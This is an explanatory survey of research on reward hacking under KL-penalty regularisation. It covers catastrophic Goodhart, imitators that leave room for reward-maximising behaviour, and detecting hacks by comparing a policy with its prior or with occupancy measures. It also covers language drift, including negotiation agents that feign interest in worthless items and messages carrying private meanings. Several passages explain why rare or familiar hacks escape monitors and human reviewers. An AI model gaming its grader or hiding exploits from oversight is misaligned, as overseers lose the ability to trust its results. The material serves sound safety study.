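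Most runs in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" set the explicit KL penalty to zero. In runs with the penalty, the policy achieved a higher proxy score at any given distance from the initial policy, but no higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. The paper cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Because the penalty widened the gap between the two scores, someone who could see only the proxy score would have overestimated the model by more.

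More preference data lets a policy move further before the proxy misleads it, but not by much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, extra divergence gains nothing and risks making the model worse. The logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the useful budget.

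They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained at least about 95% of the variation in the peak gain, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new policy, so the result describes the target of KL-penalised training better than the training itself.

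### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Whether a policy with a small divergence can gain much from the reward's errors depends on how those errors are distributed, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size increases, and light-tailed otherwise.

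A KL penalty can let through rare outputs with very large reward errors if those errors are heavy-tailed under the prior. Suppose the prior produces an error above t with probability 1/t³. A policy copies the prior, except that one time in 100,000 it produces an output with an error above a million, which raises its average reward by at least 10. The prior produces such outputs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003 nats. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00003. If the errors were light-tailed, with a probability e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same strategy would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

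Kwa and colleagues proved that if the prior's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying within the limit. If true utility is light-tailed, it barely changes when the divergence is tiny. The policy can then have a very high proxy reward while being hardly more useful than the prior. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

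Their result for light tails is more encouraging. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without bound as the penalty weakens. This result depends heavily on independence, which they think real reward models violate.

In the heavy-tailed case, hacks would be hard to find by checking outputs. In the example, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 outputs to expect to see one hack, and a statistical comparison with the prior would have almost no difference to detect. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the work, warns that such a policy could be difficult to distinguish from the prior by its actions alone. A commenter replied that training would have to encounter some of these outputs to learn them, and that such extreme rewards would be trivial to spot as outliers.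 The response in the post's discussion was that this is fair, but that future training methods might be too opaque for anyone to inspect the rewards. With present methods, the commenter's point is a good reason to log rewards as well as outputs.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed rewards. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama text looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. One of the tests on random tokens was ambiguous.

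Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, against a baseline of 0.33, but it was so improbable under the chat model that producing it just 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL penalty would easily rule out this exploit, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so worse ones may exist.

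Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which needs explaining if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are linked, so that answers with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that KL regularisation alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Catastrophic Goodhart also can't occur when the reward has an upper limit, as with tests that award 0 or 1. But the lookup table on the hard task earned only 1 and still dominated. The forum post suggests another remedy, limiting the ratio of an action's probability under the policy to its probability under the prior. With a limit of ten, the lookup table could appear in at most 10% of submissions and working code in at most 1%, so the lookup table would still be more common.

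### What an imitator cannot rule out

So far, the prior has stood for human behaviour, but in practice it is a model of human behaviour. Designers would like the agent to stay close to people they trust, but they can only keep it close to an imitator of those people. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to the imitator without being close to the people.

Suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain button, the imitator presses it one time in a thousand, and the trained agent does the same. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero. The operator's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the standard of imitation training. But the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses a button that the operator never presses. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so the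 agent and the operator can both be close to the imitator and still be far from each other.

An imitator might leave probability on the button because it has seen too little data. The deeper problem arises in situations that nobody has seen before. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^-n, so shorter programs count for more. The imitator then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the demonstrator's actions well.

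For any program that describes the demonstrator well, a second program can behave identically until some new event happens, such as the first snowfall in the records, and then switch to maximising the reward. No amount of data from before the snowfall can separate the two. The second program is longer only by the instructions needed to recognise snow and maximise the reward. If those instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps about a millionth of the first program's weight.

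When the snow finally falls, the imitator therefore assigns some probability to the demonstrator becoming a reward maximiser, even if the real demonstrator would never do so. An agent trained with a KL penalty can adopt that behaviour, because the switch adds to the divergence only once and continuing afterwards adds little more.

Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that computes x, and call the imitator ξ. Once a new event E has occurred, then for any value v below the best achievable, some policy does better than v and satisfies

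KL(π ‖ ξ) < [ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) ] / ln 2.

Here U is the reward function the agent maximises, ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound is low when the reward, the event and the last product are all simple to compute. It covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and doesn't depend directly on how much human data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still new. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, so designers could hardly loosen the KL limit as the data grew.

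The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. To test whether part of the argument applies to real models, Cohen and colleagues had an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, play a teacher in a written conversation with the unmodified Mixtral as the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The agent's network design prevented it from exceeding a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

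The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. When it was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more turns. With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the agent used much of it early to establish the silence, and staying silent then added almost no KL divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it managed this less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

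Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people being imitated. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

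The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour with little KL divergence from an imitator, though it does not test the theorem itself. The agent's exploit was also easy to see, since anyone who opened a transcript would notice that the teacher wasn't speaking. An imitator leaves extra probability on simple behaviour, which can be very conspicuous. This gives further reason to doubt that a KL penalty always produces subtle hacks.

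Cohen and colleagues do not think that a different distance would solve the problem. They show that limiting total variation distance instead would do worse, even if the imitation prior copied the demonstrator perfectly, because the only actions to become more likely would be those that maximise the flawed reward. A KL limit at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the prior.

One proposed alternative is to change the imitator. The new imitator considers every description of the demonstrator that is still reasonably credible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if the demonstrator never presses a particular button under one credible description, the imitator gives pressing it zero probability. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. With high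 probability, no action is more likely under this imitator than under the real demonstrator. When that holds, a policy that stays within a given KL limit relative to the imitator also stays within that limit relative to the demonstrator.

The drawback is that people must be available to answer requests, which become rarer over time but may never stop completely. An agent held this close to human behaviour might also miss some of the benefits of superhuman ability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation of such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

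### Constraining something other than the answer

Several recent methods constrain something other than the agent's answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) applies a KL penalty only to the prompt. As a language model reads a task, it predicts each next token of the task description, and the penalty keeps these predictions close to the original model's. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hack rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept the rates under 3%, with equal or better accuracy.

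The formula for the best policy can't account for this because it contains no penalty on the answer. The proposed explanation is that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task. This is supported by the finding that copying the internal activations for the prompt from one model to another could transfer or reduce hacking. But if an exploit did get past this kind of penalty, nothing would directly discourage strange-looking answers.

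Zhao and colleagues tried something similar in their experiment with the flawed grader. They trained the model under one system prompt but applied the KL penalty only to its answers under the default prompt. Hacking stayed at or below 0.2% under all four prompts they tested, including the one used for training, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains.

But the same method had a different effect when they trained the model to hack directly, with supervised examples of hacking. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B hacked in about 69% of cases under any prompt. With it, hacking fell to 10.7% under other prompts but rose to 74.2% under the training prompt. An evaluator who tested the model only under other prompts would have thought the problem was mostly gone.

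Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that if similar answers deserve similar rewards, a sudden spike in the proxy reward is probably an error. Their method penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards regions where the reward changes gradually.

In one test, Ackermann and colleagues trained models to solve school mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model got 37.5% of answers right before training and 1.9% after training with no regularisation. With a KL penalty, it got 55.5% right, and with gradient regularisation, 67.8%. In a similar run with no regularisation, a smaller model filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge but would look very odd to a person. Ackermann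 and colleagues warn that their method, gradient regularisation, could favour an error that is spread over a wide region of similar answers. A judge's general tendency to overrate confident prose might be an example.

They also studied a version of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Each reset multiplies the best policy by another exponential factor, so after several resets the best policy is the same as under a much weaker penalty towards the original model. Even so, lowering the penalty's weight β worked less well than resetting in their summarisation experiments, which they attribute to the resets moving training to flatter regions.

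The other option is to fix the reward. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly take the answer that a reward model scores highest out of several, then train the model to score those answers lower while still fitting the human preference data. This removes much of the overscoring that a policy could exploit. Using the resulting model to choose among summaries raised the share that beat a human-written summary from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy they then trained on it with no KL penalty moved far from the original and still performed well.

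Xu and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak against some exploits near the prior and too strict with good policies far from it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues that we can't rank methods' vulnerability by their distance from the starting model, since a small change may concentrate probability on an exploit already near that model. In one production system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at finding defects had not changed. A person reading those explanations would probably notice nothing strange.

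## Can hacking be caught by comparing a policy with its prior?

A company that trains a coding agent usually still has the model it started from, so it can run both on the same tasks and look for differences without knowing in advance what a hack looks like. How well this works depends largely on the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how much evidence a sample gives, on average, about which model produced it. A KL penalty discourages this same divergence during training.

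### How much one episode reveals

Suppose the two policies differ in only one habit. The prior puts a comment at the top of its function in 45% of submissions, and the trained agent does so in 55%. A comment raises the odds that the trained agent wrote a submission by a factor of 55/45, or 1.22, and a missing comment lowers them by the same factor. Statisticians add up the logarithms of these factors across submissions, +0.2 for each comment and −0.2 for each missing one. When the trained agent is the author, the average per submission is 0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.2, or 0.02 nats, which is the KL divergence.

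Pinsker's inequality limits what anyone can conclude from one sample. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. The inequality is

TV(π, π₀) ≤ √( KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2 ).

If a sample is equally likely to come from either policy, the best possible test identifies the right one with probability (1 + TV)/2. At 0.02 nats per episode, TV is at most 0.1, so no test based on a single episode is right more than 55% of the time. In the example, guessing "trained" whenever there is a comment reaches that limit.

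In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin used the same mathematics to define the security of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. An eavesdropper has to decide whether a message hides another, and Cachin measured security by the KL divergence between the distributions of messages with and without hidden contents.

More episodes help a great deal. An auditor can fix the rate of false alarms, meaning how often the test flags an unchanged prior, and ask how quickly misses become rarer as the number of episodes n grows. Stein's lemma, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* covers, gives the answer for the best test on independent samples:

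probability of a miss ≈ exp( −n · KL(π₀ ‖ π) ).

In the comment example, the divergence is 0.02 in either direction, so 230 episodes bring the estimated miss rate down to exp(−4.6), or about 1%. The lemma describes a long-run rate, however, and understates the miss rate for small samples. A normal approximation suggests that the auditor would need about 390 episodes to keep misses at 1% and false alarms at 5%, which is still a modest number for a company that can run the agent as often as it likes.

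An episode can also be a long text, and the divergences of its tokens add up. At 0.00001 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer has a total of 0.02 nats, so the 55% limit applies. If the evidence is spread evenly over the tokens, the best test on one answer is right about 84% of the time at 0.001 nats per token (2 nats in total) and about 99.9% of the time at 0.01 nats per token (20 nats in total). A single answer can therefore almost always be enough to tell the trained model from its prior, even when the per-token divergence looks negligible on a training chart.

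A large total divergence doesn't guarantee this, though. If all the divergence comes from one answer in a hundred, the other 99 don't help the auditor, who has to wait for the one that diverges.

### Which hacks stand out

Now suppose training makes a particular hack appear in 90% of episodes and changes nothing else. If the prior produced the hack with probability p, the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/p) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/(1 − p)).

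| How often the prior hacks | KL divergence at 90% hacking | Factor by which one hack raises the odds that the trained policy wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| One time in a million | 12.1 nats | 900,000 |
| 1% | 3.8 nats | 90 |
| 10% | 1.8 nats | 9 |
| 50% | 0.4 nats | 1.8 |

These are minimum divergences, since any other change in behaviour would add to them. The comparison is worst at detecting hacks that the prior already produces often, which are also the hacks that a KL penalty penalises least. If the prior special-cases half of all hard tasks and the trained policy still does so, the divergence is zero.

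At a rate of 90%, any hack in the table would show up within a few dozen episodes. How often the prior already hacked matters more early in training, when the hack's rate has only begun to rise. If a hack goes from one in a million to 1%, Stein's estimate gives about 460 episodes to reduce the chance of missing the change to 1%. A single appearance is close to conclusive, so almost all of the misses are runs in which the hack happens not to appear. If a hack instead goes from 10% to 11%, a rise of about the same size, the estimate is about 8,800 episodes, because the auditor has to detect a slight increase in something the prior already did.

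### Early detectors built on a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues tried this kind of comparison in 2022, with small networks instead of language models. On four of their nine flawed rewards, increasing the network's size past some point abruptly changed its behaviour and sharply lowered the true reward, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning of the hacking. They therefore built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector has to judge a policy without seeing its true reward.

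The benchmark has 74 policies for simulated traffic and a simulated epidemic. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, leaving out the ambiguous ones, and 38 of the 74 were problematic. At regular intervals during a run, a detector measured the distance between the suspect policy's action probabilities and the trusted policy's, using either the Hellinger distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The latter averages the KL divergence of each policy from their midpoint. The policy's anomaly score was either the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

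Pan and colleagues report how often a detector scores a randomly chosen problematic policy higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would get 50%. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence got 89% on one traffic task, but only 53% on the task where the hacking car stops on the ramp and 45% on the epidemic task. The range of the Hellinger distance got 71% and 88% on those last two tasks, but only 57% on another traffic task.

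Averaging may explain some of the failures. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network's hack was to impose restrictions much earlier than the smaller network did, regardless of the political cost. A difference that lasts only a few days hardly changes an average but can widen the range. The trusted policy may be another cause. On the ramp task, it was a network with one hidden layer of four units, and a policy that drove better without hacking might differ from it as much as a hacking policy would. The rankings of the detectors are also uncertain, because there were only 10 to 23 policies per task.

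They also considered adding a detector to the training objective, so that training would remove whatever it flagged. They warned that this would optimise the policy against the detector, which would have to be robust to such optimisation.

### Comparing where the policies end up

Even a tiny average difference in actions can have large consequences. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Suppose the prior has a one in 100,000 chance of swerving off at each step, and the trained policy has a one in 1,000 chance. The divergence is only about 0.004 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the prior has a 1% chance of going over the cliff and the trained policy has a 63% chance. Conversely, another policy might steer quite differently from the prior at every step and still stay safely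 in its lane.

They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. A car that has gone over the cliff stays there, so even a rare swerve changes the measure a lot. For any reward between 0 and 1, even an unknown one, the difference in average reward between two policies is at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. The comparable bound based on differences in actions is weaker by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the per-step discount. At the common setting of γ = 0.99, this factor is 100.

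The later version of this work, *Correlated Proxies*, builds a guarantee on its definition of a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under the base policy. If r is that correlation, then for any policy that does nothing the base policy would never do:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² is a divergence between the occupancy measures that averages their ratio minus one, rather than the logarithm of their ratio. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125, but a proxy gain of 0.6 or less does not guarantee any improvement.

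So the comparison can sometimes show that a policy's true reward has improved, if its proxy reward rose a lot relative to how far it moved from the base policy. Using this guarantee requires estimating r, which means measuring the true reward on at least some of the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, including the KL penalty, can give a guarantee like this in every environment.

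To estimate the difference in occupancy, they train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's situations and actions from the base policy's. Its score estimates the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, and training subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. The penalty is therefore a detector inside the training loop, an arrangement Pan and colleagues warned about.

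The experiments covered four environments. In a small grid world, an agent waters tomatoes but can also step into a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The other three are the merging traffic, the epidemic, and a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin controller is rewarded for keeping treatment cheap instead of keeping the patient healthy. For these three, the base policy was a behavioural clone of a standard model of human driving, a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies, or an existing insulin controller. Reinforcement learning also started from the clone.

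The table gives the median true reward over five runs in each of those three environments. Higher is better. The results with a penalty use the penalty strength that performed best.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 |
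| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.7 |

Starting from a clone did not prevent hacking in any of the three. Both penalties could prevent it, but the action penalty clearly improved on the base policy only in traffic, where it did almost as well as the occupancy penalty.

Designers normally can't pick the best penalty strength, because they don't know the true reward. So Laidlaw and colleagues also tried choosing the strength at which the divergence fell most sharply. With this rule, the action penalty earned less true reward than the base policy in all four environments, including −55.1 thousand in traffic. The occupancy penalty stayed at −1.25 thousand in traffic and also beat the base policy on the epidemic and the tomatoes. But on insulin it scored −182 thousand, far worse than the base policy, so the rule isn't reliable even with the occupancy penalty.

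They also tested the two divergences as detectors. They split each training run into ten segments and marked a segment as hacking if the policy had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the base policy. They then calculated how often each divergence was higher for a hacking segment than for a non-hacking one. For the divergence between actions, the figure was 79% for insulin, 82% for the epidemic, 89% for the tomatoes and 98% for traffic. For the divergence between occupancy measures, it was 94% for the epidemic and at least 99% for the others.

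These figures are much better than those on Polynomaly, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Polynomaly's detectors compared finished policies of different sizes with a small trusted network. These tests used the base policy itself as the reference, and many of the hacks were drastic. Without a penalty, the traffic policy's true reward was 25 times as bad as the base policy's. A detector that finds such failures might still miss a coding agent that special-cases a tenth of its tasks.

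The reference can also be a policy already known to be hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies to differ from one, with mixed results. In the traffic task, avoiding the hacking policy's occupancy measure worked well, but avoiding its actions failed completely. In the insulin and epidemic tasks, avoiding its actions gave higher true reward than avoiding its occupancy measure.

For a language model that only writes text, actions and occupancy measures give the same KL divergence because each partial answer can arise from only one sequence of tokens. The two divergences usually differ when an agent acts on something outside the text. A coding agent can reach the same set of files through many sequences of commands, and one unusual command can leave it with an edited test file that the prior would almost never produce. Comparing the files after each run might reveal more than comparing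 the commands, although these experiments did not include such an agent.

Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty made some difference even for text. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model using a small learned reward model, five times with each penalty. Another language model then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. Models trained with the KL penalty won between 12% and 54% of comparisons, and the 12% came from a run that hacked the reward. Models trained with the χ² penalty won between 52% and 54%.

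The χ² divergence increases much more than the KL divergence when rare behaviour becomes common. If a hack's probability rises from one in a million to 90%, the χ² divergence is about 810,000, while the KL divergence is 12.1 nats. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the χ² divergence is only 7.1. Using χ² would therefore make an obscure exploit much easier to detect, but a familiar one would still be the hardest to detect.

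### When a difference is not a hack

The size of the divergence between a policy and its prior can't show whether training has taught the agent to cheat. Suppose the prior solves a kind of task honestly 1% of the time and training raises this to 90%. The divergence is at least 3.8 nats, as it would be if a hack had gone from 1% to 90%. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy, so a detector that flags every large change will also flag legitimate improvements.

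*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program such as a test suite does the grading. The limit applies to a monitor that sees the whole training record, including every task, answer, reward and policy update, and anything computed from them, such as the KL divergence from the prior. The proof involves two possible cases for a set of answers that the grader marks as correct: either they really are all correct, or some of them are hacks.

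The grader gives the same rewards in the honest case and the hacking case, so training runs the same way and produces the same record. A monitor that relies only on that record must therefore make the same decision in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the honest case or misses the hacks in the other. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the monitor's detection rate would then equal its false-alarm rate.

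Hacking can still be caught by using information that the grader didn't use. Someone who knows what a working-days function should do can read six if-statements and see that they are a hack, whichever policy wrote them. Pinsker's inequality doesn't limit this reader, because it only bounds how well someone can tell the two policies apart. Hidden tests also work because they add information that the grader didn't use.

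Comparing the policy with its prior can still help an engineer decide which submissions to read first. The engineer could sort a day's submissions by how much more likely each was under the trained policy than under the prior. An obscure string that crashes the grader should appear near the top, but a lookup table of a kind the prior often wrote would be much further down.

Long answers make the total divergence even less informative about any one hack. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tracking the KL divergence from the supervised model as the default check, and warns that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the total. If the prior took that tone in 1% of its answers, always taking it adds 4.6 nats. If harmless changes in wording add 0.01 nats per token, they add 20 nats over 2,000 tokens, so an engineer watching the total would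 have no particular reason to suspect flattery.

The survey recommends examining the internal states of the policy and the reward model as well as outputs. It also describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which test the grader instead of measuring distance from the prior. During training, the method changes only the formatting of some of the policy's answers, damages the content of others, and records how the score changes. If the score depends on formatting but hardly drops when the content gets worse, a rising score probably means the policy is gaming the grader, even if it has stayed close to its prior.

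## Does fluent, human-like text hide reward hacking from human judges?

Someone reading a model's output usually can't check how likely it was under the prior. Reward training can damage text in ways a reader will notice, such as broken grammar, or in ways a reader may miss, such as a false claim in good English. The earliest direct tests come from research on language drift, the change in an agent's language when training rewards something other than using the language well.

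### Agents that negotiate and translate

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to split a set of books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging messages. Each side had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and neither scored anything without a deal. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One agent then negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and trained on its own score. The researchers kept the partner fixed because training both sides had led them away from human language. They also gave the agent one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning, so human text kept influencing it.

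The trained agent still predicted human messages almost as well as the imitator did, with a perplexity of 5.86 compared with 5.47 (lower is better). In negotiations with the imitator, it scored an average of 7.1, up from 5.4 for pure imitation. Against people, it scored 4.3, while the imitator scored 4.7, because more people walked away from the trained agent without a deal. The agent had learned what worked on the imitator, which was only a proxy for human partners. Agents that pursued the score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and people tolerated this less than the imitator did.

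The strongest agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message. It sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In human negotiations these phrases usually come at the end, so the agent may have learned that they help get an offer accepted. People found these messages frustrating, and the contradiction was visible in the text.

The agents also pretended to want items that were worth nothing to them, so that they could concede them later. In one negotiation, the agent asked for everything but the ball, then settled for the hats, which were worth all 10 of its points. The rules allow this, so it isn't reward hacking, but the other person couldn't detect it from the wording without knowing the agent's private values.

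*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more directly. One agent translated French image captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then rewarded the first agent when the second gave the correct German a high probability, and they trained the second agent on the first one's messages. The reward did not depend on the quality of the English. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

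| Further training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language-model and image rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without any constraint, the German improved a great deal and the English deteriorated badly. Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions, and the second agent had adapted and could still write the correct German word. A reader would notice at once that this English was wrong, but would take longer to work out what "punk" meant. Most of the improvement in German didn't require damaging the English, since training the second agent alone had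 already raised the German score to 22.37.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for messages that were probable under a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia text. This brought English BLEU back to 21.63. But the language model scored only the English message, without the French caption or the picture. "An old man in a jacket" is as good a sentence as "an old man in a black jacket", so this reward did not stop the agent from dropping the colour. Lee and colleagues give the extreme hypothetical case of agents that use a grammatical sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion.

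Adding a reward for messages that another model could match to the right picture, which was meant to constrain meaning as well, raised English BLEU to 23.65. Agents trained without the picture reward wrote English that was slightly more probable under the language model but further from the correct translation. A judge who scored only fluency would have preferred these less accurate agents.

A KL penalty toward the original translator, by contrast, would have penalized leaving out "black" if the translator normally included it, because the translator's probabilities depend on the French caption. But the penalty could preserve the meaning only as far as the original translator got it right.

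### Fluent messages with private meanings

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, divided language drift into three types. In their game, a speaker describes one of two clip-art scenes, and a listener picks the scene it thinks was described. The speaker is rewarded when an artificial listener, trained alongside it, picks correctly. The artificial listener was a proxy, because the researchers wanted messages that people could use, and they measured that true goal by having people play the listener.

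Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measured with the log-probability of a message under a general language model. Semantic drift is a mismatch between the words and the picture, which they measured with the log-probability under a model that also takes the picture as input, and with the overlap with human captions. Pragmatic drift is a difference between what a message conveys to the speaker's partner and to a person. They estimated it from the gap between the two kinds of listener, shown here for the harder pairs of pictures.

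| Speaker | Artificial listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model, then reward training | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and reward training together | 94% | 71% |
| The same, with more weight on captioning | 90% | 69% |
| Fixed captioner, learns to score its captions | 92% | 81% |
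| Fixed captioner, learns to predict the listener's choice | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that started from scratch invented a code that nobody would mistake for English, and people could only guess what its messages meant. The speaker that started as a captioning model and had no KL penalty also produced visibly odd messages, such as "it is camping camping", which kept repeating the last word. Its messages had an average log-probability of −442, compared with about −9 for the original captioner.

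With a KL penalty, the average was about −12, so the English was nearly normal. One message read "mike is sitting on the tent", which is a good sentence but was wrong about the picture. People picked the right picture 69% of the time with this speaker, compared with 62% without the penalty and 78% with the captioner before any reward training. Reward training with the penalty therefore made the speaker less useful to people, though it still sounded much like the captioner. Similarly, putting more weight on captioning made the jointly trained speaker more fluent but didn't help human listeners.

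Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether drift could occur in perfect English. Their speaker chose among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the part that chose the caption, people picked the correct picture 92% of the time and the artificial listener 88%. When training also changed both agents' image-processing networks, the artificial listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

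In one of these games the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The artificial listener still chose correctly, presumably because the two agents had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. A judge reading the message would find nothing wrong with it, and the problem appeared only when people had to act on it.

When the researchers changed the reward by replacing the artificial listener with a fixed one trained on human captions, people's success with the KL-penalised speaker rose from 69% to 75%.

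Training can even change the meaning of a fixed list of human sentences. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) studied a strategy game in which one network, the instructor, picks from 500 commands that people wrote, and another, the executor, carries them out. Both networks first learned to imitate human players, then trained together to win, with no constraint keeping them close to the prior. Their win rate rose from 30% to 66%, but the executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, which was an advantage because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game.

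A log of the commands would look normal, so someone would have to compare the commands with the units that appeared to catch the change. Training one executor with instructors from three versions of the game, each with different unit strengths, reduced these mismatches by about a third.

### What early RLHF labellers approved

In RLHF, human approval supplies the reward and is often also the test of success. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. In one task, labellers chose the happiest continuation of a book passage. They judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

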